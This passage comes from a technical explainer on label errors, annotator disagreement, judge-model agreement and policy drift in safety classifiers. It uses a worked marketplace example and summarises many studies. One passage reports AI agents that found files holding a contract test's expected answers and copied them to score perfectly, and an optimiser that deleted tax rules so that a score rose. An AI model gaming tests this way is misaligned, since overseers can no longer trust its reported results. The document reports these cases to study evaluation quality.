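But its test results will look worse than they should if the test labels contain the same kind of random error. Among the marketplace's 1,000 messages, annotators would flag 80 of the 100 violations and 45 of the other 900 messages, so 36% of the recorded violations would be wrong. Measured against those labels, a perfect classifier would have an AUROC of only 0.81. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for models that read both images and text, uses similar reasoning to defend its finding of a gap between two measures of performance.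 Swapping a share e of the labels at random multiplies the gap by 1 − 2e, so random errors can only have made it smaller. The paper concedes that errors related to the model's score could have made it larger.

Annotators' errors are rarely spread evenly. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) treats confusion between similar categories as annotators' most common error. In *Digital Guardians* (2025), Weber, Huber and colleagues had three annotators recheck 313 German newspaper comments whose hate-speech labels looked suspicious. The three disagreed with one another on 158.

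Label errors concentrated near the rule's boundary can change how a classifier ranks messages. Suppose 60% of vaguely worded messages break the marketplace's rule, and annotators give senders the benefit of the doubt, as people seemed to do in the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues. If annotators miss half of these violations and never flag a vague message wrongly, the observed violation rate is 0.30. Among plainly worded messages, 40% break the rule and annotators make 5% errors in each direction, so the observed rate is 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.4 = 0.41. The classifier will rank the plain messages as more likely violations, even though the vague ones break the rule more often. Balanced errors would do less damage. If annotators mislabelled 30% of the vague messages in each direction, the observed rate for those messages would be 0.54, and the classifier would rank them above the plain ones.

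### Outcomes that nobody reports

If victims never invent losses, r0 is zero and the formula becomes

observed rate = reporting rate × true rate

With a reporting rate of 60% for everyone, risks of 0.2 and 0.4 appear as 0.12 and 0.24. The order is still right, but every probability is too low by the same factor, so the marketplace can compensate by lowering its blocking threshold from 0.025 to 0.015.

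Reporting rates usually vary, however. Suppose messages about ordinary goods carry a 20% risk of loss, and 60% of victims report it. Messages offering counterfeit watches carry a 40% risk, but only 20% of victims report it, because the others are embarrassed about what they tried to buy. Reported losses then follow 12% of the messages about ordinary goods and 8% of the watch messages. A classifier trained on reports will rank the watch messages as safer, even though they carry twice the risk.

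Re-arrest, which Guerdan and colleagues give as a proxy for reoffending, has the same weakness. An offence appears in the data only if police discover it, so people in heavily policed areas will look more dangerous than others who offend equally often. In the extreme case, blocking prevents the outcome, so there is nothing to report.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows r0 and r1 can train a classifier as usual and reverse the formula afterwards:

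true rate = (observed rate − r0) / (1 − r0 − r1)

This turns 0.425 back into 0.5, provided that the classifier's scores are well calibrated for the noisy labels.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), change the training penalty instead. Let L1 be the penalty a score would get if the message were a violation, and L0 the penalty if it were not. With the error rates above, the corrected penalties are:

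recorded violation: (0.95 × L1 − 0.20 × L0) / 0.75

recorded non-violation: (0.80 × L0 − 0.05 × L1) / 0.75

A true violation has an 80% chance of the first penalty and a 20% chance of the second. On average, the L0 terms cancel and leave L1, the penalty the correct label would have given. The same cancellation works for true non-violations. Their second approach gives different weights to errors on recorded violations and recorded non-violations. For a yes/no verdict, this amounts to moving the threshold on the observed rate from 0.5 to 0.425. *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process* points out that methods of this kind require developers to modify the loss, and proposes leaving the training process unchanged instead.

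All these corrections need good estimates of the error rates. If annotators miss 40% of violations but the developer assumes 20%, a true rate of 0.5 appears as 0.325 and the correction raises it only to 0.37. Developers can estimate the error rates by having experts relabel a random sample, but one pair of rates can't correct for errors that cluster near the boundary. Developers would need separate rates for vague and plain messages.

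For missing positives, developers can use *positive-unlabelled learning*, which treats "no report" as unknown. In a standard method that Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published in 2008, the developer trains a classifier to separate reported cases from everything else. The developer then estimates the reporting rate as the classifier's average score on reported cases held out of training, and divides every score by that rate to get the corrected probability.

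The method assumes that every positive has the same chance of being reported, so it cannot undo the reversal in the watch example. The estimate also assumes that the inputs alone are enough to establish that a reported case is positive. This second assumption can be reasonable for a rule, for example when moderators have confirmed some violations and never looked at the other messages, but it can fail badly for losses. Suppose every outside-payment message has a 10% chance of causing a loss and buyers report half of their losses. The classifier gives each message a score of 0.05, so its average score on the reported losses is also 0.05. The method uses that average as its estimate of the share of losses that buyers report. It then divides each score by this estimate, and 0.05 divided by 0.05 gives every such message a 100% predicted chance of causing a loss.

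The marketplace could instead phone a random sample of recipients for each kind of message and ask whether they lost money. If it found reporting rates of 60% and 20%, it could divide 0.12 by 0.6 and 0.08 by 0.2 to recover the true risks of 0.2 and 0.4. Phoning recipients costs more than a statistical correction, but it lets the marketplace measure the reporting rates instead of assuming them.

### Finding suspect labels

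When errors leave a visible trace, developers can look for individual wrong labels. The usual method is to list the items where a model confidently disagrees with the recorded label and have people review them. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applied the first step to three email datasets. Its model flagged 22% of the labels in a phishing collection, 17% in a spam collection drawn from Enron's emails, and 1% in SpamAssassin's. The paper stresses that these are only suspected errors, because no person checked them.

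When people check suspected label errors, they confirm a little over half. Weber and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out their 313 suspicious comments, and a majority vote of the annotators changed 201 of the labels (64%). In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 labels in the HateXplain dataset that differed from a classifier's predictions and found problems with 335 (56%).

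In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) audited several chatbot safety tests. In their system, two AI agents argue over whether a reply breaks a written policy, and a third decides. Where the system disagreed with a label, the researchers changed the label only if three human auditors all agreed with the system. For *ATBench* (2026) and *AgentDrift* (2026), two benchmarks of AI agents' behaviour, people checked items whether or not a model had flagged them.

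| Dataset | Labels found wrong | Items that people reviewed |
|---|---:|---|
| German newspaper comments | 12.6% | 313 of 1,591, where GPT-4o disagreed |
| HateXplain | 17.4% | 597 of 1,922, where a classifier disagreed |
| BeaverTails (questions and answers) | 14.7% | Those where CourtGuard disagreed |
| ToxicChat (real chatbot conversations) | 14.4% | Those where CourtGuard disagreed |
| ATBench | 0.5% | All 1,000 |
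| AgentDrift | 0.4% | A sample of 1,200 |

The rates in the last two rows are low in large part because the developers generated the examples and settled the labelling procedure before the final check. An early AgentDrift procedure described the labels loosely, and fewer than one in ten of its labels for attacked steps were correct. The developers replaced it with explicit rules. ATBench's 0.5% covers only the verdict "safe" or "unsafe". Reviewers also made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the source of the risk or the kind of failure.

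Relabeling the German comments added 137 to the hate speech class and removed 64 from it. If the new labels are right, the original annotators had missed 34% of the hate speech (137 of 401) and wrongly flagged 5% of the other comments (64 of 1,190). Their miss rate was higher than the 20% in the worked example, and they included professional moderators.

An error rate also depends on how many people must agree that a label is wrong. In a separate check of 91 comments, each of four experienced annotators disagreed with 16 to 26 of the existing labels (18 to 29%). All four disagreed with the same label in only 5 cases (5.5%). *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) reports an error rate of 48.7% in a hate-speech dataset after taking account of who wrote each post. The rate is probably that high more because the standard was different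 than because the annotators were careless, and the paper mentions unclear standards and fuzzy boundaries between categories.

The CourtGuard audit has a similar problem, which Suleymanov and colleagues acknowledge. BeaverTails counts a harmful question as safe if the answer removes the risk. ToxicChat labels toxicity and jailbreak attempts, and some of its conversations contain no reply from the chatbot. When the auditors applied a policy about harmful replies, many labels changed because the auditors were labeling something different. Those original labels were not errors under the definition of label noise used here.

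### What relabelling does to measured accuracy

Correcting a test set can raise a classifier's accuracy by more than a better model would. These are the accuracies of three filters before and after the CourtGuard audit:

| Filter | BeaverTails, before | After | ToxicChat, before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CourtGuard (one version) | 75% | 89% | 72% | 86% |
| WildGuard | 80% | 89% | 66% | 77% |
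| Llama Guard 4 | 50% | 63% | 69% | 77% |

CourtGuard gained 14 points on each set, almost exactly the share of labels that the auditors changed. This is expected because the auditors reviewed only labels that differed from CourtGuard's answers, so each change turned one of its apparent errors into a correct answer. WildGuard's lead on BeaverTails disappeared, and it is impossible to tell from the audit how much of that lead was real.

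Weber and colleagues warn of the same bias in their own results. After the relabelling, GPT-4o's accuracy with no examples in its prompt rose from 80% to 88%. Google's Perspective API, which had narrowly led on accuracy at one threshold because it flagged very little, fell from 81% to 80%. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4o's recall rose from 77% to 95%, while the recall of a classifier trained on the newspaper data stayed at about 85%. Changing 201 labels to match GPT-4o's majority verdict should have raised its accuracy without examples to about 93%, and Weber and colleagues do not explain why it rose less.

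In principle, reviewers can easily avoid this bias by also checking a random sample of unflagged items, as *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), an audit of a language-processing benchmark, suggests. Nobody rechecked the other 1,278 German comments because GPT-4o agreed with their labels. If a random 100 of them had contained 3 errors, that would suggest about 38 errors among all 1,278. Reviewers should also not know which items the model flagged.

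A few wrong labels can change a ranking when the leading systems score within a point of each other, as that audit also notes. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels in a test of whether models report seeing objects that aren't in a picture, and some of the top-scoring models fell to the bottom of the ranking.

Test sets made of hard cases need particular care, since an item can look hard only because its label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found wrong labels on about 36% of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. Accepting corrected answers raised the best model's accuracy from 42.5% to 53.0%. Safety teams who build tests from their filters' past failures probably collect wrong labels in the same way. On another image collection, ImageNet-A, judge models missed almost all the errors that a human annotator found, so they can't simply replace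 human reviewers in checking labels.

### When the test set shares the error

Random errors in a test set lower the scores of good classifiers, so developers have some chance of noticing them. A systematic error that appears in both the training and test data can leave the score unchanged. Suppose 20 of the marketplace's 100 violations say "cash on collection is fine too", and annotators always mark this phrase as allowed although the policy forbids it. A classifier trained on their labels learns to ignore the phrase. On a test set from the same annotators, it catches all 80 recorded violations, so its measured recall is 100%, although its true recall is 80%. A classifier that correctly flagged all 100 would appear to make 20 false accusations and would score worse than the first. A bigger test set labelled the same way would give the same result.

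*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found an error of this kind in DetectRL, a dataset for detecting text written by AI. In one test set, 336 of the 1,008 records labelled as human contained machine text, as did 10,847 of 32,574 records in the matching training set, about a third in each case. The dataset's makers introduced the mistake when they split their source material, and the original files still had the right labels. Keyword tagging can also produce wrong labels. *Protect* (2025) reports that many labels in public safety datasets were assigned this way, without regard to context. A filter that learned only the keywords would do very well on a test labelled by the same method.

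Sometimes every label in a benchmark measures the wrong thing. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng et al., 2026) tested a detector on 44 benchmarks of AI misbehaviour and examined cases where it confidently disagreed with the labels. One benchmark was meant to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to a user's mistaken belief, but its label recorded only whether the answer was correct. Giving the detector the true answer raised its AUROC on this label from 0.540 to 0.941. When the label instead recorded whether the answer had moved towards the user's suggestion, the same information lowered the AUROC from 0.712 to 0.288. The label in a prompt injection benchmark similarly depended on how accurately the model did the injected task.

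A wrong label does more damage when developers use the test to improve the system. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes software that turned contract reviewers' feedback into labels. If certain text was missing from a record, the software labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. It labelled one agreement compliant even though mandatory tax clauses were missing. An AI system correctly flagged the omission, and the test counted this as a false positive. An automated optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the system's instructions, and the score went up.

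Wahi's team found another faulty label that proved useful. One case in a 47-case contract test required the system to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation. No honest reading of the contract would produce that answer, yet some runs scored 47 out of 47. The AI agents in those runs had found files containing the expected answers and copied them. Without access to the files, the same system scored 68%.

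## Disagreement between annotators

Two annotators who give the same message different labels haven't necessarily made a mistake. What their disagreement means depends on the target.

### Rules, opinions and forecasts

Under a rule-defined target, disagreement points to a problem that someone can fix. Suppose two annotators disagree on how to label "Cash on collection is fine too". One of them may have misread the marketplace's guideline and need more training, or the guideline may not cover such offers and its writers need to add a ruling.

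With opinion labels, the researcher wants to know how people split, such as how many say yes when the marketplace asks whether a message feels pushy. Kappa then measures how divisive the question is, and is of little use for judging how carefully people worked. If 40% say yes, some of them may have clicked the wrong button, but there is no right answer to check against, so a careless answer looks the same as an unusual opinion.

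Under an outcome-defined target, people can disagree in their forecasts, but the event settles the label. Two fraud analysts may disagree about whether a buyer will lose money, but the buyer's bank statement will later show whether it happened. Agreement between forecasters isn't strong evidence that they are right, either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgements of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance. Annotators can still disagree about an outcome label when they have to judge the event itself. For harmful answers, for example, Luo and colleagues' two judge models had a kappa of 0.61.

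### Three sets of instructions for the same posts

Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement in the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned 60 British crowd workers to one of the three sets of instructions below. They used only posts that had split an older dataset's annotators two to one. For half of these posts, the majority had chosen "hateful".

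| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 | 67% |
| Criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 71% |
| Criteria, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 | 68% |

The last column shows chance agreement, calculated from the kappa formula as (agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa). For the first group, who gave their feelings, this is (0.739 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 67%, which means that one of the two options received about 80% of the group's answers. This group agreed only 7 percentage points more often than chance, out of a possible 33, while those with detailed guidelines agreed about 22 points more often than chance, out of a possible 29.

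The first and third groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about among themselves, which is further evidence that the third group fell back on its own opinions. All three groups would probably agree more on ordinary posts, because the researchers chose contested ones.

An agreement rate of 93.7% shows that annotators applied the guidelines consistently, but it is not evidence that the guidelines identify harmful posts. For example, annotators could agree almost perfectly on whether a message mentions a bank, even though that would be a useless label for scams.

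### Finding the cause

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) separates three causes of disagreement over safety labels. If annotators misunderstand the task, they need clearer instructions and quality checks. If the policy is ambiguous, its writers need to clarify it. If people hold different values, someone has to decide how the policy should account for them. The last two causes overlap, since clarifying a vague policy often means choosing between values.

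Researchers fitted a small set of readable rules to each annotator's labels, because asking annotators to explain themselves is expensive and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. They used the DICES dataset, in which 123 people each rated 350 chatbot conversations. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's replies, but some people's labels followed what the user had written, so they had misunderstood the task. Others marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy didn't clearly settle either case. The fitted rules are only approximate, and in tests on five judge models they matched the models' labels 71 to 83% of the time.

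A more direct method is to have annotators record which clause of the guideline applies. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, tested this on 200 news sentences that annotators had to classify as subjective or objective. One pair of annotators chose a class in the usual way. Another pair saw only the 12 clauses, without the class each belonged to, and picked the ones that applied. The researchers then derived the class from the clauses this pair had picked.

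The second pair chose different clauses for 115 sentences. For 66 of those, both choices led to the same class, so ordinary labels would have hidden the disagreement. After discussion, the pair settled 25 cases by choosing clauses that neither had picked at first. The pair using ordinary labels reported relying more and more on their own criteria.

Recording clauses took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for ordinary labels. The pair of annotators who recorded clauses also agreed slightly less on the final class than the other pair. A safety team could reserve the method for a sample of items, or for the weeks when a guideline is new. Annotators who pick clauses without seeing the verdict give something close to fact labels, which produced extra violations in the experiments by Balagopalan and colleagues.

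### Combining the votes

Suppose five annotators label "Cash on collection is fine too". Ana and Ben mark it as a violation, and Carla, Dev and Eva don't.

A **majority vote** records "no violation". If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of five annotators is right 94% of the time. Majority voting is therefore a reasonable default for a rule with a clear answer, but it gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one.

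An **annotator-reliability model** weights the votes. Suppose Ana and Ben each catch 90% of violations and the other three catch 50%, while all five wrongly flag 5% of permitted messages. If the message breaks the rule, the chance of this pattern of votes is 0.9² × 0.5³ = 0.101. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.05² × 0.95³ = 0.0021. With 10% of messages breaking the rule, the probability of a violation is

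(0.1 × 0.101) / (0.1 × 0.101 + 0.9 × 0.0021) = 0.84

so the model overturns the majority.

The marketplace wouldn't know those error rates in advance. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them without knowing the correct labels. The marketplace can start by treating the majority labels as correct and calculating each annotator's error rates from them. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each message is a violation, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. GLAD, an extension described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), also estimates how easy each item is. In GLAD, an annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 1, but only 55% of the time when the ease is 0.1.

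*Label Curation Using Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Dawid–Skene model assumes that each item has one true class and that annotators' labels are independent once that class is fixed. The first assumption fits labels defined by a rule but not labels that record opinions. The second fails when annotators misread the guideline in the same way. If Carla, Dev and Eva all believe that offers of cash are allowed, they will outvote Ana and Ben on every such message. The calculation then starts from wrong labels and can count Ana's and Ben's correct flags as errors. Adding one sentence to the guideline to clarify that offers of cash are not allowed would fix this more reliably than any weighting of the annotators' labels.

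**Training on label proportions** preserves the disagreement. If two of five annotators flag a message, its target is 0.4, and the classifier learns to predict the share of annotators who would flag it. This suits opinion labels, but five annotators give a very rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 85%. Röttger and colleagues think a representative picture takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. They mention one study that recruited 641 annotators but covered only 15 posts.

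When a rule defines the target, the proportion of annotators who flag a message reflects both gaps in the guideline and annotator error. A score of 0.6 could mean that the guideline has a gap, or that the message plainly breaks the rule and 40% of annotators missed it. The marketplace can still use split votes to choose which messages a supervisor should review.

**Modelling each annotator** means predicting each of the five annotators' answers separately, so the developer can see who disagrees as well as how many. For a rule-defined label, this is most useful for diagnosing how individual annotators apply the rule. If the model predicts that Carla will always allow offers of cash, a supervisor knows what to discuss with her.

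**Jury learning** lets the developer choose whose predicted answers count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for rating toxic comments in which the developer allocates seats to groups of annotators. The system draws jurors to fill the seats, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings. It repeats this process many times and reports the median of the averages.

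Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design their own juries of annotators. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset's implicit jury, and using them changed 14% of classifications. This is good evidence that the choice of annotators matters, but it doesn't show that the new classifications were better. Gordon and colleagues also cite a toxicity classifier whose AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the test accounted for annotators outside the majority.

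Suppose the marketplace asks which messages feel pushy. Ana and Ben are buyers, and the other three annotators are sellers. Giving buyers three of the five seats on the jury could reverse the result, and the marketplace might have good reasons to do that. But changing who sits on the jury for the payment rule would change the policy without anyone writing the change down. For that rule, a jury is more useful earlier, when the marketplace is deciding what the rule should be.

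Oesterling and colleagues suggest another way to include minority views, which is to add each under-represented group's distinctive rules to those learned from the majority. But their models can learn only reasons to call a text unsafe, so adding rules can only make the policy stricter, even if some groups think the majority flags too much.

### When experts disagree

Expert annotators can still disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians on conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses. When clinicians scored the same response as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71 to 77% of the time.

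OpenAI calls this level of agreement between clinicians "fair" reliability but gives no kappa, and the percentage alone is hard to interpret. An agreement of 74% would mean a kappa of 0.48 if clinicians called half of the responses undesirable, but only 0.19 if they called 20% undesirable.

OpenAI's automated tests rated its new GPT-5 model 91% compliant with the company's guidelines in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. That figure could be accurate even though clinicians often disagree about individual responses, because it measures compliance with one written standard.

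To study why clinicians disagree, Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists train together for 90 minutes and then rate 360 chatbot responses on eight five-point scales. The reliability of the ratings, measured by the intraclass correlation (roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor.

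Agreement was worst on the scale for boundaries and disclaimers. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for the response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. This second psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which reflects neither standard.

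Jafari and colleagues see this disagreement as a conflict of values that better measurement can't remove. For a rule-defined target, though, a developer could choose one standard and add it to the rubric, and the psychiatrists could probably apply it consistently even if they disliked it. Their agreement wouldn't show which standard is better for users, and because the prompts were synthetic, there are no user outcomes to compare.

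Intraclass correlation may also overstate the disagreement, because it falls when the responses are similar in quality and there is less real variation to detect. The researchers emphasise that experts disagreed most on the most dangerous topics, but the differences between topics were small. Ratings deviated by an average of 0.60 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for those about ADHD.

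Experts may be most useful where other annotators disagree. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 items from a TikTok dataset on hostility to immigrants. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 96.3% of the items where the crowd had been unanimous and on 71.8% of the items where it had not.

### Judge models as annotators

Judge models can reduce disagreement when a guideline is too long for people to remember. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, three human annotators and three judge models labeled 392 test conversations using the same detailed documents, one of which was over 300 lines long. For intent to commit non-violent crime, the people were unanimous on 70% of conversations and the models on 92%. The gap was much smaller for harassment and hate speech, where the people were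 unanimous at least 95% of the time.

The researchers examined the cases where the human and model majorities differed. Some annotators had put a conversation in only one category when several could apply. Others had flagged death threats with no identifiable target, which did not count under the document's rules. These annotators failed to apply the rules, so the models' higher agreement seems to be a real improvement. But the models judged one category at a time, and people might do better if they worked that way too.

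The models also helped find gaps in the rules. On real ChatGPT conversations, the three leading models still disagreed 191 times. The researchers checked a sample of these cases by hand and found that most were ambiguous, with each model citing a different provision of the same document. Their method turns such cases into proposed amendments, which a person reviews.

With vaguer criteria, judge models disagree much more. Oesterling and colleagues had five models judge a set of questions and answers about drugs and weapons that had no detailed guidelines, and every pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20% of the set. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) reports substantial disagreement between leading models about whether an AI agent's message leaks private details or omits necessary ones. Showing the models human labels for the same prompt increased agreement between every pair. It also brought the models'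 judgments closer to the researchers' own labels, though the researchers checked this on only 30 items.

Developers usually validate a judge model by comparing its labels with those of a few people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators, two per response, checked a judge on 90 responses. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), about as often as they agreed with each other. An overall agreement rate can hide a consistent bias. In the TikTok study, the judge and the expert disagreed on 29 of the 120 items, and in 26 of those the judge labelled the item hostile and the expert did not. The expert applied the label only to posts that degraded migrants as a group, not to support for restrictive immigration policy.

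Agreement among several judge models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 people as the right answer. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

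equivalent judges = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong when they agreed. Weighted voting and the Dawid–Skene model closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

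Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem on safety data. Their judges chose the better of two answers in 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences:

| Panel | Average judge's accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent judges | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five small models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.27 | 2.95 | 66% |
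| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.37 | 68% |
| Six leading and five small models | 67% | 0.25 | 3.11 | 71% |

The three leading models came from different companies, but their majority vote did no better than the models did on average. On another dataset, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between Google's own models. Anyone who uses models from several companies to find gaps in a guideline may therefore miss gaps that the models all fill in the same way.

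Some of these shared errors may come from wrong human labels. If a human label is wrong and all three models are right, the calculation counts three matching errors. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among the small models. Wrong labels could matter more for accurate judges, which make fewer real errors.

As with other suspected label errors, people need to check a random sample that includes items on which all the judge models agreed. For opinion labels, a panel of judge models would be a poor substitute for people even if the models shared no errors. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that judge models tend to agree with one another more than human annotators do, so using them instead of people can hide the differences of opinion that a survey is meant to find.

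## What happens when the policy or the world changes

Even a correct label can go out of date. Researchers use the word *drift* for a change over time in the inputs a classifier sees or in the correct label for a given input. Safety teams face three kinds of change, and each affects different labels:

| Change | Marketplace example | Old rule labels | Old outcome labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Swindlers write "vouchers" instead of "gift cards" | Correct, but none cover the new wording | Correct, but none cover the new wording |
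| New rule for the same inputs | The terms now allow cash on collection | Some are wrong | Correct |
| New relation between inputs and outcomes | Banks start holding suspicious transfers | Correct | Accurate about the past, misleading about next month |

New inputs change how often each x occurs, but not P(Y = 1 | X = x). A new rule changes that probability by redefining Y, and a change in the world affects it by making the same event more or less likely.

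A company chooses when to change its rules, so although many labels can become wrong overnight, it can prepare new ones in advance. Outcomes change without notice. Suppose banks begin to hold suspicious transfers, and the loss rate for the marketplace's outside-payment messages falls from 10% to 2%. With $200 at stake, the expected loss per message falls from $20 to $4, so blocking a message, at $5, now costs more than it saves. The loss classifier still scores these messages at 0.10 because their text hasn't changed.

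The marketplace would be slow to detect the change. With a 30-day window, its labels for March's messages aren't complete until the end of April. If its filter blocks all such messages, it never gets any labels for them. Delivering 20 of them at random each month would help a little, but even at the old 10% rate there is a 39% chance of at most one loss, so a single month with few losses is weak evidence that the rate has fallen. With 100 deliveries, the chance of four or fewer losses is about 2% at the old rate and 95% at the new one.

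### Which labels Meta's 2025 revision changed

On 7 January 2025 Meta rewrote its hate-speech policy and renamed it "Hateful Conduct". The new policy allows users to allege mental illness or abnormality on the basis of gender or sexual orientation, and to argue for keeping people out of military, police and teaching jobs because of their gender. Meta deleted a line that banned comparing women to household objects or property. It kept many other bans, including those on comparing people to insects because of their ethnicity or religion.

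Here is how the revision affects the labels of some invented posts:

| Post | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Calls gay people mentally ill | Violation | Allowed |
| Calls members of a religion mentally ill | Violation | Violation |
| Argues that women should not be police officers | Violation | Allowed |
| Describes women as household property | Violation | Needs a fresh reading |
| Compares an ethnic group to insects | Violation | Violation |
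| Criticises a government's immigration targets | Allowed | Allowed |

The first two posts contain the same insult, and one is now allowed only because of its target. The post about household property needs to be reviewed again because Meta removed a ban without explicitly allowing what it had banned, so another clause might still prohibit the post. A post can also break two clauses at once, so the first post would still be a violation if it also contained a slur.

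These changes loosened the rules, so only the old violations need relabeling. How much work that takes depends on what the annotators recorded. If they recorded only "hateful: yes", someone has to reread every positive example. If they recorded the clause, as in the experiment by Ruggeri and colleagues, reviewers can go straight to the posts filed under the changed clauses. If they recorded facts, such as the kind of insult and the group it targets, a program can compute most of the new labels. Tightening a rule usually takes more work, because the new violations are somewhere among the negatives. The marketplace would have to reread 100 messages if it relaxed its payment rule, but search 900 if it extended the rule.

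The test set needs new labels at least as urgently as the training set. Suppose a test set has 100 violations and a policy revision permits 30 of them. A classifier that was perfect under the old policy now has a precision of 70%, but it still scores 100% against the old labels.

Meta also said it would require more confidence before its systems took content down, and would wait for a user's report before acting on less severe violations. Neither change makes existing labels wrong. Meta can raise the confidence threshold without relabelling anything, but relying on reports changes which posts reviewers see and therefore which new labels Meta collects.

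If a classifier had predicted whether users report distress after reading a post, the revision would have left its old labels correct. Its accuracy could still change in the future, since people who see more of these posts may react to them differently.

### Relabelling and retraining

Developers traditionally respond to a new rule by relabeling the examples and retraining the classifier. OpenAI points out that this can be slow and expensive because it requires many examples. Developers also have to remove or correct the old examples. If half the training posts that call gay people mentally ill have the old label and half have the new one, the classifier will learn to score such posts at about 0.5, which is wrong under both policies.

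Filters trained under a single policy tend not to apply a new rule given to them as an instruction, although updating them this way would take less work. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a test from pairs of nearly identical images, one harmful and one edited to remove the harm. People labelled the same images under five policies, marking none unsafe under the most permissive and 59% unsafe under the strictest, which forbids even a kiss. Piao and colleagues found that filters fine-tuned on one policy did much worse under unfamiliar ones, and that some lost part of their general ability to follow instructions.

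The case for retraining is still strong when a policy is stable and the volume of content is large. The alternatives are to correct the existing classifier's outputs without retraining it, or to use a classifier that takes the policy as input.

### Correcting the verdicts of a fixed classifier

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a small add-on for an existing classifier. The classifier labels a prompt and its reply as safe or unsafe. The add-on uses the classifier's internal values for that pair to estimate the probability that the verdict is correct under the policy of the company using the classifier. If the probability is below 0.5, the add-on flips the verdict.

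The add-on can work because the classifier is a fine-tuned language model, and its internal state contains more information about a text than its verdict reflects. For example, a classifier trained to ignore promises of help may still represent that a reply contains one. The add-on cannot recover information that the classifier doesn't represent.

The add-on has two error estimators, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" verdicts, because the two go wrong in different ways. A "safe" verdict can only be wrong by missing a violation, and an "unsafe" verdict can only be wrong by blocking something harmless. Suppose a single estimator gives a group of items the same score. In this group, 80% of the verdicts are "safe" and 90% of those are correct, while only 40% of the "unsafe" verdicts are correct. The best single estimate for the group is

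0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

so the add-on would flip nothing. With separate estimates, it would flip the "unsafe" verdicts, most of which are wrong.

Sandoval and Topcu tested three classifiers on two public datasets. In the table, "agreement" is the share of final verdicts that match the policy label, and "recovered" is the share of unsafe items missed by the classifier that the add-on caught:

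| Classifier and dataset | Agreement | Recovered | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.787 → 0.920 | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.864 → 0.926 | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
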